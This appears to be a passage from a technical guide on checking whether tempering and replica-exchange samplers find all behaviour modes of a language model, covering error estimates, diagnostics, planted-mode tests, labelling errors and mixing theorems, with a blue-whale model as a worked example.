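### Following the mode labels over time

The next check is to label every text on the target's rung and plot the labels in order. A mode's share is the fraction of time the chain spends in it, so the precision depends on how often the chain enters and leaves. If the lengths of the stays vary like random waiting times, a share f estimated from n visits has a standard error of roughly

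f(1 − f) · √(2/n).

With ten visits, this is 2 percentage points for a share of 5 per cent and 11 points for a share of 40 per cent, no matter how many steps the run has.

Gallegos-Herrada and colleagues report enough detail to apply the formula. They fitted two models of blue whale diving behaviour, each with ten replica-exchange runs from random starting points. Each run was planned for two million iterations, and they discarded the first million.

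| | Basic model | Model with sound exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the smaller mode in each run | 15.8–21.8% | 0.27–0.48% |
| Average share | 18.1% | 0.39% |
| Standard deviation between runs | 2.0 points | 0.06 points |
| Visits implied by the formula | about 110 | about 80 |
| Round trips in each run | 78–92 | 53–75 |

The million retained iterations thus amounted to only about a hundred visits to the smaller mode, similar to the number of round trips. The ten runs agree well on the modes they found, including one with less than half a per cent of the probability, but they would agree just as well if they had all missed a third mode.

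### Round trips and swap rates

Round trips show whether states from the hot end reach the target's rung. If there are none, the ladder has a bottleneck or the run was too short. But a state can complete a round trip without changing mode, so it helps to record which mode it is in when it leaves the target's rung and when it returns.

The fewer independent states the hottest rung produces, the more likely the run is to miss a mode. If a mode holds 0.1 per cent of the probability on that rung, 20 independent states have a 98 per cent chance of including none from it. As in a pilot run, the swap rates may look excellent until a chain reaches the mode.

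Swap rates can also be misleading when the hot distributions favour the wrong region. Gallegos-Herrada and colleagues found that tempering the priors in their whale models pushed the hot chains towards models in which the animal's behavioural state hardly ever changes. They warn that this makes swap rates an unreliable measure of performance. They solved the problem by tempering only the likelihood.

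### Comparing runs and methods

Researchers often compare runs with the Gelman-Rubin diagnostic,

R̂ ≈ √(1 + B/W),

where B is the variance of the runs' averages and W is the average variance within a run. A value near 1 is supposed to indicate agreement. For the mode label in the basic whale model, B is 0.0004 and W is 0.148, so R̂ is 1.001.

This measure is too lenient for mode frequencies. With the same W, a common limit of 1.01 would allow the runs' estimates to have a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points around an average of 18 per cent. It is better to report each run's share and calculate the standard error from the spread of these shares. If no run has visited a mode, B and W are both zero for that mode's label, so the diagnostic is undefined. Woodard and colleagues add that the diagnostic works very poorly when some modes attract far fewer starting points than others.

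A second sampling method provides a stronger test if it can find modes that the first one misses. Replica exchange and annealing are not very independent if both start from ordinary generation, because both will miss a behaviour that the model almost never produces. Bidirectional Monte Carlo can fail in the same way when neither direction visits a mode. It is better to start the ladder from ordinary drafts and the annealing run from the seeded mixture.

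When two methods disagree by more than their standard errors, at least one of them is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. Prat Pou and colleagues could settle this for a two-dimensional Ising model because it has an exact solution.

### Tests with a known answer

One can test a sampler on a model small enough to enumerate. A vocabulary of four tokens gives about a million texts of ten tokens, so a computer can calculate the exact share of every mode at every exponent. Liu and colleagues used this kind of check on a language model with 100 million possible sequences.

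Some models allow exact answers at larger sizes. A restricted Boltzmann machine has connections only between its visible and hidden units, so Prat Pou and colleagues can sum over one layer analytically. With 784 visible and 20 hidden units, this leaves about a million terms to sum instead of 2⁸⁰⁴.

For a full-sized language model, one can plant a mode by adding a second distribution to the target:

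π(x) ∝ p(x) + c · r(x).

Here r could be the same model's answers to a different prompt, such as one that asks for a poem. The planted part holds exactly c/(1 + c) of the probability, or 5 per cent if c is 1/19. Direct sampling from the two prompts gives the correct frequency of every label. The user can run the chain with proposals from the original prompt only and see how well it recovers the poems. The test gets harder as the original prompt produces poems less often.

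A single planted mode has no known share when the rest of the target is a sharpened distribution, since the total of p(x)^β is unknown. Two planted modes still have a known ratio. In the target

π(x) ∝ p(x)^β + c₁r₁(x) + c₂r₂(x),

the sampler should return them in the ratio c₁ to c₂, provided that the two do not overlap and the first term adds almost nothing to either. Making r₁ cover ten texts and r₂ a million would test whether the sampler can handle modes of unequal width.

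Someone other than the person who tunes the sampler should choose the planted mode, because a person who knows about the mode can easily adjust the settings until the sampler finds it. A sampler that passes this test can find modes of that size, width and rarity, but it may still miss a real mode that is narrower or harder to reach.

### How the choice of labels affects the verdict

All these comparisons depend on the rule that assigns states to modes. In the basic whale model, the average maximum depth of the deepest type of dive is about 173 metres in one mode and 216 in the other. Gallegos-Herrada and colleagues could therefore separate the modes with a threshold on this one parameter, but they say that such clear separation is rare. The average time at the surface after the shallowest type of dive is 68 seconds in one mode and 72 in the other, with overlapping 95 per cent intervals. A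 label based on that parameter would mix the two modes, and a sampler stuck in one would look much like a sampler that visits both.

Labelling errors can make a stuck chain look as if it mixes well. If a classifier mistakes 5 per cent of prose answers for code, a chain that never leaves prose will seem to make frequent short visits to code. Ten such chains will all give 5 per cent as the share of code. Runs that start in code would reveal the problem, because they would give a very different share.

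If the error rates are known, one can correct the estimate. For a classifier that detects a share s of true cases and wrongly flags a share e of the others, the corrected frequency is

(observed frequency − e) / (s − e).

With s = 90 per cent and e = 2 per cent, an observed frequency of 6.4 per cent corresponds to a true one of 5 per cent.

Broad labels can hide missing modes. For example, a sampler may produce the right share of code but miss one of two common approaches in prose. Labelling the same texts in several ways, such as by strategy, length and final answer, helps detect these gaps. Labels chosen after reading the samples have no category for behaviours that never appeared in them.

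### Modes of unequal width

Longer runs solve many of these problems, but for some targets the necessary length grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Woodard and colleagues prove this for targets with a narrow mode and a wide mode of comparable probability. Two quantities determine how hard it is to find the narrow mode A:

- Persistence γ is A's share at exponent β divided by its share in the target, with a maximum of 1.
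- Conductance Φ measures how readily the local moves at exponent β cross the boundary of A.

For parallel tempering, they prove that

spectral gap ≤ 12 · (largest value of γ · Φ at any exponent).

The chain needs on the order of 1/gap steps to lose its dependence on the starting point, where gap is the spectral gap. If A is hard to enter on the cold rungs and has almost no probability on the hot ones, the product is small at every exponent. Adding more rungs does not help, because the bound already covers all exponents.

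In the paper's main example, the target has two bell-shaped modes in M dimensions, with equal probability but different widths. With widths of 6 and 5 and M = 35, the paper's formula gives the narrow mode about 51 per cent of the probability at β = 1, 4 per cent at β = 0.5 and 0.3 per cent at β = 0.1. The share at β = 1 is not exactly half because the overlapping tails are cut off. With 350 dimensions, the narrow mode's share at β = 0.5 would be about 10⁻¹⁴.

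Mixing can be this slow even when the hottest chain moves freely and chains at neighbouring temperatures often swap states. Woodard and colleagues suspect that finding very narrow modes at unknown locations is hard for any algorithm, so the theorem is not necessarily a reason to prefer another sampler.

### Abrupt transitions

Tempering fails on a second kind of target because the distribution changes suddenly at one temperature. In *Simulated Tempering and Swapping on Mean-Field Models*, Bhatnagar and Randall (2015) give the full proof of a result they announced in 2004 about the three-state Potts model. In this model, each of n sites has one of three colours, and configurations with more matching pairs of sites are more probable.

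At high temperatures the colours are evenly mixed, and at low temperatures one colour dominates. At the critical temperature, the mixed state and the three dominated states all have substantial probability, but the configurations between them are improbable. At temperatures clearly above the critical one, the dominated states have exponentially little probability. A chain therefore cannot drift from the mixed state into a dominated one. Bhatnagar and Randall prove that the mixing time at the critical temperature grows exponentially with n, whichever temperatures are used, as long as their number grows only polynomially.

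The exponential growth can start very slowly. At the critical temperature, the states at the top of the barrier have half their sites in one colour and a quarter in each of the others. According to the formula that Woodard and colleagues use for the colour proportions, these states are less probable than the peaks by a factor of about e^(0.00113n). This factor is about 3 for 1,000 sites, 80,000 for 10,000 and 10⁴⁹ for 100,000. The theorem would therefore hardly matter for a small system, but the barrier would be impossible to cross in a large one.

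Tempering can even make a sampler slower. Bhatnagar and Randall study a restricted Potts model in which the first colour is always the most common and the third the least common. At a certain temperature, simulated tempering takes exponentially longer to mix on this model than the same local moves without tempering. This contradicts the common belief that unnecessary tempering slows a sampler by at most a factor polynomial in the number of temperatures.

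They also propose replacing the usual ladder with "entropy dampening" distributions, which use known properties of the target. They prove that these give polynomial mixing for the two-colour Ising model at any temperature and with any external field. In the abstract they claim the same for the three-state Potts model, but in the main text they write that the techniques do not seem to extend to it immediately.

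### When tempering is provably fast

A companion paper, *Conditions for Rapid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering on Multimodal Distributions* by Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), gives four conditions that together guarantee polynomial mixing for a fixed number of modes:

1. At every temperature, the local moves mix quickly within each mode.
2. The hottest chain moves quickly between the modes.
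3. Neighbouring temperatures overlap sufficiently within each mode.
4. No mode's share becomes much smaller on the way from the target to the hot end.

The fourth condition holds automatically if the modes are mirror images of each other, as in the Ising model without an external field. It also holds for two bell-shaped modes of equal width, even if one is much more probable. For example, a mode with 5 per cent of the target's probability has about 19 per cent at β = 0.5 and approaches 50 per cent as β goes to zero. The larger mode's share never falls below half, so neither mode becomes hard to find on the hot rungs. Tempering can fail badly, however, if the modes have unequal widths.

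The proof's lower bound on the spectral gap is of little use for choosing a run length. With two modes and four rungs, the bound is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ even if every chain draws perfect samples and all rungs have the same distribution. The chain would then converge almost at once, but the bound guarantees convergence only on a scale of eight million steps.

The annealing theorem by Agarwal and colleagues allows wells of different widths. It is compatible with the negative result on narrow modes because the two theorems vary different quantities. Agarwal and colleagues keep the number of dimensions fixed and lower the temperature, so the ratio between the wells' shares approaches a constant. In the theorem on narrow modes, the number of dimensions grows, and this ratio on the hot rungs grows exponentially with it. For language models, longer texts are more like additional dimensions than a lower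 temperature, so the negative result is probably the better guide.

### Do language models meet these conditions?

The theorems describe families of ever larger problems, whereas a particular model with a particular length limit is a single problem. One can still estimate how well a language model meets each condition:

- Hot chain: if the hottest rung is the model itself at β = 1, it can generate a new independent text every round, so the second condition holds. The ladders of Theodoropoulos and colleagues stop above β = 1, so they need a separate test.
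- Overlap: the swap rates should be calculated separately for each label. An average of 30 per cent could consist of frequent swaps between prose answers and hardly any between code answers.
- Shares: ordinary generation gives each behaviour's share at β = 1. If code makes up 1 per cent of ordinary answers but 50 per cent of the sharpened target, its persistence at the hot end is only 0.02.
- Mixing within a mode: this is the hardest condition to verify, because a strategy can contain many smaller modes. Runs that start from very different texts with the same label provide a partial test.

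Language models probably violate the condition on shares more severely than the other conditions, because some behaviours can be worded in far more ways than others.

Repetitive text could also cause an abrupt transition, like the one in the earlier example with a billion texts. Suppose an ordinary answer is one of e¹⁵⁰ equally probable texts, while a loop begins with probability one in a million and continues for 500 tokens, each with probability 0.99. The loop's total probability is about 7 × 10⁻⁹ at β = 1, 0.3 per cent at β = 1.1 and 99.9 per cent at β = 1.2. A chain that starts from ordinary drafts would almost never find the loop.

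A user can test for this by writing such a loop and starting a cold chain from it. If that chain stays in the loop while others stay in ordinary text, the user cannot estimate the relative shares of the loop and ordinary text from the run. A histogram of log-probabilities from both kinds of chain would have two separate peaks.

The short runs by Theodoropoulos and colleagues do not show whether mixing times grow polynomially or exponentially with text length. A more informative experiment would measure the average number of rounds between label changes for texts of 100, 200, 400 and 800 tokens. The growth is polynomial over this range if each doubling of length multiplies the number of rounds by the same factor, and exponential if each additional 100 tokens does. If it is exponential, a longer run will not help much with long texts.

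### Reporting mode frequencies

A report of mode frequencies should state:

- the target, including the model, prompt, exponent, length limit, any token filter and the scale of any reward;
- the labelling rule, its error rates, the share of texts that fit no label, and whether anyone changed the rule after seeing the samples;
- the ladder or schedule, the number of steps and the starting text of each run;
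- the frequencies from every run, with the number of visits to each mode and a standard error based on the spread between runs;
- the result of a test with a known answer, including how rare and how narrow the planted mode was;
- any failed runs and the reason for excluding them.

A report should also give other results separately for each mode. In the basic whale model, the typical number of feeding lunges in the middle type of dive is 0.04 in one mode and 2.8 in the other. The weighted average of about 0.5 does not describe either mode.

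An estimate of zero should be reported with an upper limit. If 500 independent draws from the target contain no examples of a behaviour, its share of the target is below 0.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the draws come from another distribution, this limit applies only to the behaviour's share of that distribution. With a weight of 50, as in the opening example, a sampling share of 0.6 per cent would correspond to 30 per cent of the target.

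For two known behaviours, a suitable statement might read: "Code made up 38 per cent of the target, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Ten runs, five of which started in code, visited it 70 times in total. We found no third behaviour, but the runs could have missed one that the model rarely produces."
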